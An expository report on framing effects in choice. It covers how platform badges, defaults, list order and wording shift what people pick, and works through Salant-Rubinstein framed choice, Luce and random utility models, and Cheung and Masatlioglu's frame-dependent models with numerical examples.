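# Framing Effects in Choice: How Displays, Recommendations and Labels Change What People Pick

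## What a frame is and how choice models describe a decision

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are presented differently. Psychologists first studied how the wording of a question changes the answers, and economists later built such effects into formal models of choice. Online shops, streaming services and freelance marketplaces now produce framing effects on a large scale by deciding which items to display first, recommend or mark with a badge.

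Someone who searches Amazon for headphones sees a page of products, one of which may carry the label "Amazon's Choice". In *How Platform Endorsement Shapes Consumer Search and Choice in Online Retail*, Lill, Gallitz and colleagues (2026) studied such pages with a browser extension that could leave the badge in place, hide it or move it to a different product. According to *The Power of the Badge*, a summary from the research centre that issued the paper, shoppers were 15.8 percentage points more likely to click on the endorsed product than on others, and 11.6 points more likely to put it in their cart. When the extension hid or moved the badge, 53% of the click advantage and 42% of the cart advantage remained. So roughly half of the advantage came with the product, and the rest depended on the badge. Amazon tends to give the badge to cheaper, better-rated items, so some advantage would be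 expected without it. The estimates are imprecise, as one might expect on a page with many other cues, such as search rank and Prime eligibility.

*The Value of Platform Endorsement* (Bairathi, Zhang and Lambrecht, 2024) reports a larger experiment, in which a freelance marketplace randomly divided 598,772 users into two groups for 27 days in 2019. Both groups saw the same kind of listings under the same ranking algorithm, but only one group saw an endorsement badge on selected services. Among users who came across a service that qualified for the badge, showing the badge raised clicks on those services by 25.0% and sales by 40.6%. A badge can have this effect by making an option seem better, drawing attention to it, or giving buyers information about its quality.

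### The extended choice function

Standard theory describes a choice situation only by the set A of available options. *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) adds a frame f, which is observable information that is "irrelevant in the rational assessment of the alternatives" but still affects the choice. An extended choice function c assigns to every pair (A, f) the option c(A, f) that the person picks from A. If c(A, f) and c(A, g) differ, switching from frame f to frame g has changed the choice.

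Suppose a shopper is looking at three pairs of headphones, x, y and z, and values them at 5, 3 and 2.

The first example is a default, the option a shopper gets unless they ask for something else. The frame is which option is the default. Under Salant and Rubinstein's rule, the shopper adds a bonus β to the default's value and keeps the default if the total is at least as high as the value of every other option. Otherwise the shopper takes the most valuable option. With a bonus of 2.5, the shopper keeps y if it is preselected, because y's value of 3 plus 2.5 is more than x's value of 5. If z is preselected, the shopper switches to x, because z's value of 2 plus 2.5 is less than 5.

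For a list, the frame is the order of the items, and the shopper follows a rule that the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. The shopper goes down the list and takes the first item whose value exceeds a threshold, or the last item if none does. If the threshold is 2.5, which x and y exceed but z does not, the shopper buys y from the list z, y, x and x from the list x, y, z.

In the advertising example, the frame is the number of advertisements, i, for each item, and the shopper picks the item with the highest score, which is i times the item's value, u. Suppose x has a value of 5 and y has a value of 3. With one advertisement each, the shopper picks x. A second advertisement for y raises its score to 6, so the shopper picks y instead.

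The advertising rule also gives a reason to record the frame. Enough advertisements can make any of the three items win. An analyst who had the purchases but not the advertising would find x, y and z each chosen at some time from the same set, and could conclude nothing about what the shopper values. The list rule misleads in a different way. Without the order of the list, the analyst would find that the shopper sometimes bought x and sometimes y, and might infer indifference between them, although this shopper values x at 5 and y at 3 and merely stopped looking once something was good enough. (Salant and Rubinstein are wary in any case of reading people's well-being off their choices.)

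The notation can also describe cases that have nothing to do with framing, and Salant and Rubinstein warn against using it that way. They imagine a matchmaker who picks a man from a set A for a particular woman f. This can be written as a pair (A, f), and the choice may well vary with f. But matching the same man with a different woman is a different outcome, so the matchmaker has good reason to choose differently. Information that matters to a rational assessment of the options is not a frame.

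This warning is hard to apply to badges. On the freelance marketplace, an algorithm awarded the badge partly on price, average rating and number of completed orders, so a buyer who gave it some weight was not obviously making a mistake. On a strict reading of Salant and Rubinstein, such a badge is partly evidence and only partly a frame. In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) use the word more broadly, counting as framed any product that a seller displays, recommends, endorses or labels. They allow that consumers may take these cues as relevant to their own preferences. The broader use is more practical because an analyst can see a badge but usually cannot see what a buyer inferred from it. In this sense, a frame is an observable feature of the presentation that changes choices without changing what is on offer.

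### Rewording the facts and marking the options

Sellers can frame a product by restating a fact about it. In Cheung and Masatlioglu's example, the same food can be described as "25% fat" or "75% lean". Sellers can also put a "best-seller" banner on one item without changing any descriptions. Most psychological research on framing concerns rewording, and much of it goes back to one question that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981.

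Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, reprints the question with its original results. Participants imagine that a disease is expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 people read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In that group, 72% chose A, the certain option, and 28% chose B. A second group, of 155 people, read about the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die, and under Program D there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose C, the certain option, and 78% chose D.

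Programs A and C are the same, as are B and D, and all four give 200 survivors on average. A person may reasonably prefer either the certain outcome or the gamble, but a preference that reverses with the wording is inconsistent with standard theory.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each additional life counts for slightly less than the one before. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives the exponent that Tversky and Kahneman later estimated, 0.88, which allows a rough calculation if we ignore the theory's separate adjustment of probabilities. Saving 200 people is worth 200^0.88, or about 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the certain option looks better. In the version about deaths, losing 400 people weighs about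 195 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 weighs about 186, so the gamble looks less bad.

Replications have found the same effect, but smaller. Kühberger reports a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of this type, in which 63% of participants chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss. That gap is 22 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original study. The Many Labs project, in which 36 teams repeated the experiment, estimated the effect at between 53% and 67% of its original size. A survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic found an effect about as large as in Many Labs.

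At least one replication has clearly failed. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) reports asking 1,000 Americans in September and October 2020 a version of the question about loosening their state's pandemic restrictions. The gap between the two wordings was about 5 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The new text repeated the figure of 600 in the version about lives saved, which made it easier to see that the options were equal on average. Gaines doubts that this is the main explanation, because the answers departed most from the original in the version about deaths. Gaines also collected 11 other estimates from the same year. Most were at least as large as the Many Labs result, though none matched the original, so the failure looks like an exception that hasn't been fully explained.

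Part of the effect may come from what the question leaves out. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested how much of the effect depends on such gaps. In the study, 1,697 US adults each answered four questions, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual incomplete descriptions, they chose the risky option 23.8% of the time when outcomes were described as gains and 47.5% of the time when they were described as losses. With complete descriptions of both options, they chose it 25.0% and 34.9% of the time. Completing the descriptions removed more than half of the difference but left about ten points, whereas earlier, smaller studies had typically found no remaining effect.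 The remaining difference is better evidence that wording itself affects choice, because the complete descriptions left no missing outcomes for readers to fill in.

Medical statistics can produce a similar shift. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, discuss an experiment on lung cancer treatments in which 18% of participants preferred radiation to surgery when they read how many patients survived, and 44% did when they read the equivalent numbers for how many died. Blume and colleagues treat the two descriptions as separate statements that a person may or may not connect. A more sophisticated decision maker notices that 90 in 100 patients living through an operation is the same fact as 10 in 100 dying from it, and can translate either description into the other.

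A badge has no such translation. Moving "Amazon's Choice" from one pair of headphones to another does not restate anything about either pair, and a shopper cannot undo the change by arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman used "frame" for the decision maker's conception of the problem, which the wording controls only partly. A badge, by contrast, is on the page, where a researcher can record it, remove it or give it to another product. This report is mainly about marking, and the models that describe it build on a few older tools.

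### Menus, rankings and weights

Standard choice theory studies how choices change with the menu, the set of available options. A choice function d assigns to each menu S one option d(S) from that menu. If the shopper takes x when all three pairs of headphones are available, then d({x, y, z}) = x.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that removing options a person did not choose leaves their choice unchanged, so a shopper who takes x from {x, y, z} must also take x from {x, y}. If this condition holds for every menu, the shopper always picks the highest-ranked available item from a single ranking. That ranking can be constructed by listing the shopper's pick from the full menu, removing that item, and repeating with the remaining items until none are left. Economists describe a choice function with such a ranking as maximising utility.

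Limited attention is enough to break the condition. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a person who notices items in a fixed order and can examine only the first two. Suppose our shopper notices z first, then y, then x. With all three on the page, the shopper compares z with y and buys y. Without the unchosen z, the shopper compares y with x and buys x.

Sales data usually come from many people at once, and they do not agree. The random utility model handles this by assuming that each person picks the option they value most and that values differ across people, or across occasions for the same person. With three options there are six possible rankings, and the model is a list of how common each one is. Consider 1,000 shoppers:

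| Ranking, best to worst | Shoppers |
|---|---|
| x, y, z | 300 |
| x, z, y | 200 |
| y, x, z | 214 |
| y, z, x | 86 |
| z, x, y | 125 |
| z, y, x | 75 |

When x, y and z are all in stock, 500 people buy x, 300 buy y and 200 buy z. If z sells out, the 200 people who wanted it buy their second choice instead, which is x for 125 of them and y for 75. Sales of x rise to 625 and sales of y to 375.

A full list of rankings becomes unmanageable quickly, since ten products already have more than three million. The Luce model, better known in applied work as the logit, replaces the list with one positive number per option. If w(x) is the weight of x, the probability that someone chooses x from a menu S is

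P(x, S) = w(x) / (sum of the weights of all options in S).

Give the headphones weights of 5, 3 and 2. The formula then fixes the shares for every menu:

| Menu | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y and z | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| x and y | 62.5% | 37.5% | not available |
| x and z | 71.4% | not available | 28.6% |
| y and z | not available | 60% | 40% |

Only the ratios between weights matter, so 50, 30 and 20 would give the same table. The odds of x against y are 5 to 3 whether or not z is in stock. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is almost all that the Luce model assumes. As *Markov Stochastic Choice* (2024) recounts, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce showed in 1959 that choice probabilities follow the formula if and only if every available option has some chance of being chosen and the odds between any two options do not depend on the others.

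The 1,000 shoppers fit the formula, apart from rounding, but a random utility model need not. If everyone's first choice stays the same but all 200 people who like z best have y as their second choice, then x and y sell 500 each when z sells out, and the odds move from 5:3 to 1:1. The population then violates the condition on odds, even though each shopper follows a ranking and so satisfies the condition on choice functions. Rejecting the Luce model therefore does not show that anyone chose irrationally.

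*Markov Stochastic Choice* also describes a search process that leads to Luce's formula. A shopper moves back and forth between items, and for each pair the ratio of the two transition probabilities equals the ratio of the weights. If x has weight 5 and y has weight 3, a move from y to x is five-thirds as likely as a move from x to y. The paper points out that these moves depend on utility alone, not on salience or position. To capture the effect of a badge, the model would have to let salience affect the moves.

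### Fixed options and a changing framed set

A fully general theory would use a choice function c(F, S), where S is the set of available options and F is the set of marked ones. Testing it would require observing choices under every combination of the two. Cheung and Masatlioglu instead fix S at the full set X and let only F vary. They have in mind the many online shops, such as Amazon, where the range of products is close to constant.

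The framed set F contains the options that are marked when the person chooses. With three pairs of headphones, there are eight possible framed sets, from the empty set (no badges) to all three pairs. A choice rule c assigns a pick to each framed set. The pick must be in X but need not be in F, because people also buy things without a badge.

This has the form of an ordinary choice function with F in place of S, but an item that loses its badge, unlike one removed from the menu, is still for sale. Suppose y and z carry badges and the shopper buys x, and then the shop takes the badge off z. The independence condition for ordinary choice functions applies only when the chosen option belongs to the smaller set, and x was never in the framed set, so models of marking need a condition of their own.

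Frames also allow many more patterns of behaviour. With two options, a classical choice function describes only one real decision, the choice from {x, y}, so there are only two such functions, and each maximises some utility. With frames, the same two options give four situations (no badge, a badge on x, a badge on y, badges on both) with two possible answers in each, which makes 16 choice functions. With three options, the count rises from 24 without frames to 6,561 with them. The larger number is useful to researchers because data can contradict a theory that permits only a few of these patterns.

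In the probabilistic version, Cheung and Masatlioglu write ρ(x, F) for the probability that someone chooses x when F is the framed set. For any F, these probabilities add up to one across all the options in X, framed or not. An option outside the menu has probability zero by definition in the classical setting, whereas an option outside F may have the highest probability of all.

In this setting, the basic Luce model predicts 50%, 30% and 20% under all eight framed sets, because its formula does not depend on F. In the freelance experiment, the ranking algorithm was the same for both groups and the badge alone raised sales of the endorsed services by 40.6%, which is hard to reconcile with that prediction. Some part of the model therefore has to change with the framed set, and the simplest candidate is the value a person attaches to a marked option.

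## Framing that adds value to an option

Cheung and Masatlioglu's frame-dependent utility model gives every option x two numbers. The plain value u(x) is what the option is worth to the shopper without a mark. The number v(x) is what a mark adds to it, which can be zero but never negative. When F is the framed set, the total value of x is

U_F(x) = u(x) + v(x) if x is in F, and u(x) if it is not.

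The shopper picks the option with the highest total from everything on sale. The model assumes that there are no ties.

The three pairs of headphones from the earlier example, x, y and z, have plain values of 5, 3 and 2. Here, a badge would add 2 to the value of x, 3 to y and 1.5 to z.

| Badges on | Value of x | Value of y | Value of z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5 | 3 | 2 | x |
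| x | 7 | 3 | 2 | x |
| y | 5 | 6 | 2 | y |
| z | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | x |
| x and y | 7 | 6 | 2 | x |
| x and z | 7 | 3 | 3.5 | x |
| y and z | 5 | 6 | 3.5 | y |
| x, y and z | 7 | 6 | 3.5 | x |

If y has a badge, the shopper picks it unless x has one too. A badge on z never changes the choice, because z is worth only 3.5 even with the badge.

Salant and Rubinstein's rule for defaults is a special case in which the shop marks one option at a time and the bonus is the same whichever option it marks. The general model allows any number of marks and lets the bonus differ between options, but a mark still changes the value of only the option that carries it.

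The same equations also describe real improvements to an option. Cheung and Masatlioglu mention same-day delivery and a 15% discount, where v(x) would measure how much the faster delivery or lower price is worth to the buyer. A positive v therefore doesn't by itself mean that the buyer has made a mistake.

### Which choices fit the model

An analyst sees choices, but not u or v. Cheung and Masatlioglu show that suitable values of u and v exist exactly when the choices satisfy one condition, which they call Independence of Irrelevant Framed Alternatives. It requires the choice to stay the same when an option the shopper did not choose loses its badge. In symbols, if F′ is a subset of F, and c(F) is not among the options that lost their badge, then c(F′) = c(F).

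Under this condition, giving y a badge can leave the choice unchanged or switch it to y, but it cannot move the shopper from z to x. Suppose a shopper buys z when no option has a badge and x when only y has one. Neither x nor z has a badge on either page, so their values stay the same, and no choice of u and v can produce both purchases.

Cheung and Masatlioglu split the condition into two halves, according to whether the chosen option has a badge. If it has one and keeps it while other options lose theirs, the choice must stay the same. This half looks just like the ordinary independence condition, with framed sets in place of menus. If the chosen option has no badge, the choice must also stay the same when its rivals lose theirs. Ordinary choice theory has no counterpart to this half. The model satisfies both halves because the chosen option's total does not change and its rivals' totals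 can only fall.

Two options, a and b, are enough to show what the condition excludes. The table lists the eight of the 16 possible patterns in which the shopper picks a when both options have badges. The other eight are the same with a and b swapped.

| No badge | Badge on a | Badge on b | Badges on both | Half for badged choices | Half for unbadged choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | a | a | holds | holds |
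| a | a | b | a | holds | holds |
| b | a | b | a | holds | holds |
| b | a | a | a | holds | fails |
| b | b | b | a | fails | holds |
| a | b | a | a | fails | fails |
| b | b | a | a | fails | fails |
| a | b | b | a | fails | fails |

Three of the eight patterns fit the model, and so do their three mirror images. A shopper who buys b when neither option has a badge but switches to a when only b has one (b, a, a, a) violates the half for unbadged choices. A shopper who buys a only when both options have badges (b, b, b, a) violates the half for badged choices, because the shopper rejects b when both have badges but switches to it when its badge is removed.

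In both cases b's own badge seems to put the shopper off. If v could be negative, those two patterns would fit, and so would every other row except the last. With two options, the condition mostly tests whether badges ever make an option look worse. It becomes more demanding with more options, since the model allows 6 of the 16 patterns for two options but only 33 of the 6,561 for three.

Cheung and Masatlioglu prove in Theorem 1 that the condition is also sufficient when the dataset includes every framed set of up to three options. If the condition holds in such data, some values of u and v reproduce all the choices. For ten products, this means observing at least 176 of the 1,024 possible framed sets.

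The proof treats plain x and badged x as separate items and ranks all such items together. Whenever the shopper picks one item while another is on the page, the picked item ranks above the other. The condition prevents contradictions in this ranking. Suppose the shopper picked badged x over badged y on one page and badged y over badged x on another. Removing every badge except those on x and y would make the two pages identical, and the condition would then require the shopper to pick both x and y from that page.

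Framed sets of three options are needed to rule out cycles. Suppose that badged x ranks above badged y, and badged y above badged z. Now put badges on all three:

- If the shopper picked z, then z would still be the choice after x lost its badge. But the shopper picks y when only y and z have badges.
- If the shopper picked y, then y would still be the choice after z lost its badge. But the shopper picks x when only x and y have badges.
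- If the shopper picked something without a badge, it would still be the choice after z lost its badge, which again contradicts the choice of x.

So the shopper picks x, and badged x ranks above badged z, as required. Comparisons that the choices don't settle can go in any order that keeps each badged item above its plain version. We then assign higher numbers to items higher in the completed ranking. A plain item's number is its u, and a badged item's number is its u + v.

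### What the choices reveal about u and v

The data can reveal only the order of the options' values, and only part of that order. The choice on a page without badges identifies the option with the highest plain value. Putting a badge on one other option at a time then shows which options beat that favourite when badged, and pages with two badges show how those options rank against each other when badged. By Cheung and Masatlioglu's Proposition 1, any two versions of the model that fit the same choices must match on these points but can differ on everything else.

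In the headphones example, an analyst with all eight choices would learn that x has the highest plain value and that a badge lifts y, but not z, above plain x. The analyst could also infer that the badge adds something to x, since badged x beats badged y, which beats plain x. But plain values of 5, 1 and 4 with bonuses of 6, 9 and 0.5 would have produced the same eight choices. In that version, plain z is better than plain y, and y's badge adds three times as much as in the original.

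Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, explain why choices do not reveal the lower part of the ranking. Every page offers the shopper's favourite, x, either plain or badged, and the shopper likes the badged version even more. They therefore never choose anything they rank below plain x. Even a complete record of their choices under every set of badges would not show whether they would buy y or z if x went out of stock.

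### From one shopper to a population

In the frame-dependent random utility model, each person in a population follows the frame-dependent utility model with their own u and v, and their combined choices give the shares ρ(x, F). Because different values of u and v can lead to the same behaviour, Cheung and Masatlioglu count choice types, each of which specifies what someone picks from every framed set.

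A choice type in this model is a priority list and a fallback. The shopper buys the first option on the list that has a badge, or the fallback if none of them has one. The fallback is always on the list, since a badge cannot make it less attractive. In the headphones example, the shopper's list is x then y, and the fallback is x. With three options, lists of one, two and three entries give 3, 12 and 18 types, which add up to the 33 patterns mentioned above. Six options give 9,786 types, compared with 720 rankings in the ordinary random utility model.

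Even with so many types available, the model can't fit all sales figures in which badges help the options that carry them. Cheung and Masatlioglu give an example in which a shop sells a, b and c. Without badges, 70% of shoppers choose a. When only b or only c has a badge, 45% choose a, and when both have one, 10% do. No population that follows the model can produce these figures, although it seems sensible that a loses buyers as more of its rivals get badges.

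A badge on b costs a 25 points of its share, and a badge on c also costs it 25. Nobody moves towards a in exchange, because a new badge can attract people only to the option that carries it. Now consider someone who deserts a when b and c both have badges. That person must prefer badged b or badged c to plain a, and would have left for that option even if it had been the only one with a badge. So at most 25 + 25 = 50 points of shoppers can leave, but 60 did. The sum

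0.70 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.10 = −0.10

gives the discrepancy. One way to account for it would be that 10% of shoppers ignore a single badge but react to two, perhaps because two badges look like a shortlist. Such people would break Independence of Irrelevant Framed Alternatives. To be consistent with the model, a's share on the page with two badges would have to be at least 20%, and no more than 45%.

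The four shares rule out the model even if the shop sells hundreds of items besides the three products, provided that those items have no badges on the four pages, because the argument does not depend on the number of other options. Sampling error matters more, since if a shop estimated each share from a separate group of 100 shoppers, the standard error of the sum would be about 9 points, and a result of −10 would be weak evidence. With 1,000 shoppers in each group, the standard error would be about 3 points.

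The same thing can go wrong when a has a badge of its own. In another of Cheung and Masatlioglu's examples, 80% of shoppers choose a when only a has a badge, 65% when either b or c has one too, and 40% when all three do. Adding one badge takes 15 points from a, so adding both should take at most 30, but it takes 40. The 65% and 40% figures would be unobjectionable if they came from menus instead of framed sets. Everybody picks a from a menu containing only a, so its share would start at 100%. Adding b or c alone would take 35 points, so adding both could take up to 70, and it would take only 60. A test designed for menus therefore can't be reused for badges without changes.

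### The Block-Marschak sums

Both calculations belong to a family of sums named after Block and Marschak, who introduced them for ordinary menus around 1960. For an option a that has a badge in F, the sum is

q(a, F) = Σ (−1)^|B∖F| ρ(a, B), over all framed sets B that contain F.

The exponent is the number of options that have a badge in B but not in F, so the terms alternate in sign as badges accumulate. Cheung and Masatlioglu add a second set of sums for options without a badge. If a is not in F,

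y(a, F) = Σ (−1)^|B∖F| ρ(a, B), over all framed sets B that contain F but not a.

With three options, y(a, ∅) is the calculation that gave −0.10, and q(a, {a}) is the one with 80%, 65% and 40%.

If the model is right, each sum y(a, F) is the share of people whose fallback is a, who stay with it when every option in F has a badge, and who would leave it for any other option that got one. So y(a, ∅) is the share who buy a on a page without badges but would leave it for any other option with a badge. The calculation starts with the 70% who buy a, then subtracts the 45% who would stay if b had a badge and the 45% who would stay if c had one. That subtracts the 10% who would stay in either case twice, so the calculation adds that 10% back. The result is −10%, and a share cannot be negative, so no population that fits the model could make these choices.

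Similarly, q(a, F) is the share of people who prefer badged a to every plain option and to every other badged option in F, but prefer every badged option outside F to badged a.

Cheung and Masatlioglu arrange these shares in a flow diagram. Each node is a framed set, with all the options at the top and the empty set at the bottom. Everyone starts at the top, where every option has a badge. We take the badge off whatever a person picks, which moves them down to a smaller framed set, and see what they pick there. We repeat this until they pick something without a badge. They then leave the diagram, because removing the remaining badges would not change their choice.

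q(a, F) is the amount that flows down from F because people there pick a, and y(a, F) is the amount that leaves at F because people there pick a without a badge, which Cheung and Masatlioglu call a leakage. At every node below the top, the inflow equals the flow further down plus the leakages. Each route from the top to an exit represents one choice type and shows that type's priority list and fallback. With three options, our headphones shopper follows the route a, b, exit with a, where a is x and b is y.

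The diagram for ordinary menus is simpler. In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) trace it to the mathematician Samuel Fiorini. It has no leakages because people can only choose from the menu. Every complete route corresponds to a ranking. Falmagne proved in 1978 that choice shares from menus fit the random utility model exactly when none of the q sums is negative.

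A test with badges requires both kinds of sum, q and y. Cheung and Masatlioglu prove in Theorem 2 that, when the analyst has the shares for every framed set, the data fit the frame-dependent random utility model if and only if every q and every y is non-negative. With three options, there are 24 inequalities to check. They are necessary because, under the model, each sum is a share of people and so can't be negative. They are sufficient because non-negative flows can always be divided into routes, and the amount on each route gives the share of one choice type.

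### Recovering the choice types

Cheung and Masatlioglu carry out this division for a market with two options. Option a gets 60% of sales when neither option has a badge, 70% when only a has one, 10% when only b has one, and 40% when both do. None of the sums is negative, so the data fit the model. The test is lenient here, because given the 70% and the 10%, the data would still fit if the other two shares were anything between those figures.

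We can follow 100 shoppers through the diagram. When both options have badges, 40 pick a and 60 pick b. We first remove a's badge for the 40 who picked a. Ten shoppers buy a even when only b has a badge, so 10 of the 40 stay with a and leave the diagram, while the other 30 switch to b. We then remove b's badge for the 60 who picked b. Thirty shoppers buy b even when only a has a badge, so 30 stay with b and leave the diagram, while the other 30 switch to a.

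This identifies two types of shopper, the 10 who always buy a and the 30 who always buy b. The other 60 respond to badges, and in the diagram they all continue to the page without badges. On that page, 60 of the original 100 shoppers buy a. Ten of them are the shoppers who always buy a, so 50 of the 60 who respond to badges must buy a there and 10 must buy b.

The data do not show which arrivals buy which option. The 10 who buy b could all come from the group that picked a when both options had badges, all from the group that picked b, or some from each. The table gives three of the possibilities, in shoppers per 100.

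| Choice type | No badge | Badge on a | Badge on b | Both | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | a | a | a | a | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always b | b | b | b | b | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| List a, b; fallback a | a | a | b | a | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| List b, a; fallback a | a | a | b | b | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| List a, b; fallback b | b | a | b | a | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| List b, a; fallback b | b | a | b | b | 0 | 5 | 10 |

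All three answers, and anything in between, reproduce the sales figures exactly, but they differ in which shoppers respond to badges. When the shop goes from no badges to badges on both options, a's share falls from 60% to 40% under every answer. In Answer 1, 30 shoppers switch from a to b and 10 switch from b to a. In Answer 3, 20 switch from a to b and nobody switches the other way.

If one shopper has the list a, b and fallback a, and another has the list b, a and fallback b, swapping their fallbacks leaves every total the same. Caradonna and Turansick show that two populations of choice types produce identical shares under every framed set if and only if a series of such swaps turns one into the other. From total sales, we can tell how many people buy a on each page, but not whether the same people buy it on different pages.

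The resulting range can be wide. In one example, voters have ordinary rankings of four transport policies, and suburban commuters make up three-eighths of the population. Vote shares for every possible menu of policies would be compatible with a commuter share anywhere from one-quarter to five-eighths.

Recording the same people's choices on more than one page would narrow the range. In the two-option market, we would only need to know how many people buy option a on both the page with no badges and the page where both options have one. Subtracting the 10 who always buy a would leave the number with the list a, b and fallback a, and the rest of the table would follow. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that, in a broader class of models, repeated observations can identify types that a single set of totals cannot. They also warn that policies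 based on average responses may do badly, because the average type may not match any actual person.

Without such records, the analyst has to choose an answer by convention. Cheung and Masatlioglu use a convention from earlier work on rankings. It assumes that people who reach the same page behave alike from then on, whatever route they took. Of the 60 people who reach the page without badges, 50 buy a, so a is assigned as the fallback to five-sixths of each group of 30, or 25 people in each, as in Answer 2. The convention always yields a single answer when the data fit the model, but nothing in the sales figures supports that answer over the alternatives.

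### What the model leaves out

The requirement that v is never negative excludes shoppers who distrust badges. Someone might take a "best-seller" banner as a sign that a product is bland, or assume that the seller paid for it. One person's choices can reveal this distrust, as the two-option table showed, but combining many people's choices can hide it. Suppose one shopper buys b only when there are no badges, and another buys b only when b alone has a badge. Together they produce the same totals as one shopper who always buys a and one who buys b whenever a has no badge. These totals pass the test, even though badges put off the shopper who buys b only without them. Failing the test is strong evidence against the model, but a group whose combined data pass may still include people who dislike badges.

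The model also assumes that a badge on one option does not change the value of another. A shopper who sees a badge on one pair of headphones might conclude that the pairs without one are worse, or might think better of another pair from the same brand. Sales data can partly test this assumption. Under the model, an unbadged option can never gain sales when a rival gets a badge, so such a gain rules the model out. Losses are harder to interpret, because they can occur whether the badge makes the rival look better or the unbadged option look worse.

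We also cannot tell from the choices alone whether a badge works through value in the ordinary sense. A shopper who overlooks y until it has a badge makes the same choices as one for whom u(y) is very low and v(y) is large.

Comparing shares across framed sets also makes sense only if the same population, or a random sample of it, sees each set. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, shows how the comparison can mislead otherwise, using menus instead of badges. Half the users of a delivery app prefer a sushi restaurant and half prefer a pizzeria. The app adds an upmarket sushi newcomer, from which nobody orders, to the feeds of 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. The older sushi restaurant then receives 90% of the orders from feeds with the newcomer and 10% of the orders from feeds without it. Nobody's choice depended on the feed, but an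 analyst might conclude that the newcomer makes the older restaurant look good by comparison.

Wang proves that any choice data can come from rational people if the platform can assign menus according to their tastes. The result concerns menus, but personalised badges create the same difficulty. If a shop gave each customer a badge on the item they were about to buy anyway, the v estimated from sales would be large even though the badge had no effect. Randomisation avoids this problem, so the experiment on the freelance marketplace is more informative than ordinary sales records would have been. Without randomisation, it helps to know how many people saw each version. In the delivery example, Wang uses those numbers to show that between 45% and 50% of all users would order from the older sushi restaurant if everyone saw the newcomer, far below the 90% in the raw data.

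Finally, the full test for a population needs the choice shares under every framed set, and the number of framed sets doubles with each additional product. Ten products require 1,024 sets of shares and 10,240 inequalities. Chang and colleagues face a similar problem with menus. They treat the shares for unobserved menus as unknowns and check whether any values would satisfy all the inequalities. They point out that this approach works for choice models in general, so it should carry over to framed sets. They tested a dataset with 25 options in about 25 minutes, using algorithms built on this approach and a consumer graphics card, while the best existing method took 57 hours. Memory limits their programs to between 24 and 35 options on a desktop computer, depending on the algorithm.

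Faster computing does not replace the missing observations. When a shop has tried fewer framed sets, there is more freedom to fill in the rest, so its data can pass the test more easily. A shop with thousands of products that marks one or two at a time could check individual sums, like the one with 70%, 45% and 10%, but would have far too little data to run the whole test. Cheung and Masatlioglu's framed Luce model needs far less data because it describes the population with two numbers per option.

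## A logit model with framing weights, and the errors made without them

The framed Luce model gives each option x two numbers, a base weight u(x), which is positive, and a framing weight v(x), which is zero or more. The option weighs u(x) + v(x) when it has a badge and u(x) when it doesn't. As in the ordinary Luce model, its share of purchases is its weight divided by the total. In Cheung and Masatlioglu's notation,

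ρ(x, F) = (u(x) + v(x)) / (u(X) + v(F)) if x is in F,

ρ(x, F) = u(x) / (u(X) + v(F)) if it is not.

The denominator is the sum of all the base weights plus the framing weights of the options in F. Here u and v determine how often people pick each option, whereas in the frame-dependent utility model they determined which option one shopper picked. A badge can therefore raise an option's share without making it the most popular.

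The three pairs of headphones from the earlier example, a, b and c, have base weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a badge adds 3 to b's weight. Without badges, the total weight is 10 and the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. With a badge on b, the total is 13, so a gets 5/13 of sales, b gets 6/13 and c gets 2/13. The table also covers badges that would add 2 to a's weight and 1.5 to c's.

| Badges on | a | b | c |
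|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| a | 58.3% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| b | 38.5% | 46.2% | 15.4% |
| c | 43.5% | 26.1% | 30.4% |
| a and b | 46.7% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| a and c | 51.9% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| b and c | 34.5% | 41.4% | 24.1% |
| a, b and c | 42.4% | 36.4% | 21.2% |

### Two conditions on the shares

Strong Luce-IIA requires the odds between two options to stay the same as long as neither of them gains or loses a badge. The odds of a against c are 5 to 2 when nothing has a badge, and they are still 5 to 2 when b has one. The condition also covers pairs in which one or both options have badges. For example, a with a badge outsells b without one by 7 to 3, whether or not c has a badge.

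This condition alone would permit badges that put buyers off. If a badge on b cut b's weight from 3 to 1, a's share would rise from 50% to 62.5% and c's from 20% to 25%, and the odds between them would not change. A second condition, F-Regularity, rules this out by requiring that an option without a badge never gains share when another option gets one.

Cheung and Masatlioglu prove that, with at least three options, the shares fit the framed Luce model exactly when they satisfy both conditions. The analyst needs the shares for every framed set of up to two options. With ten products, that means 56 framed sets, compared with 1,024 for the full population test. The theorem assumes that every option has some chance of selling on every page.

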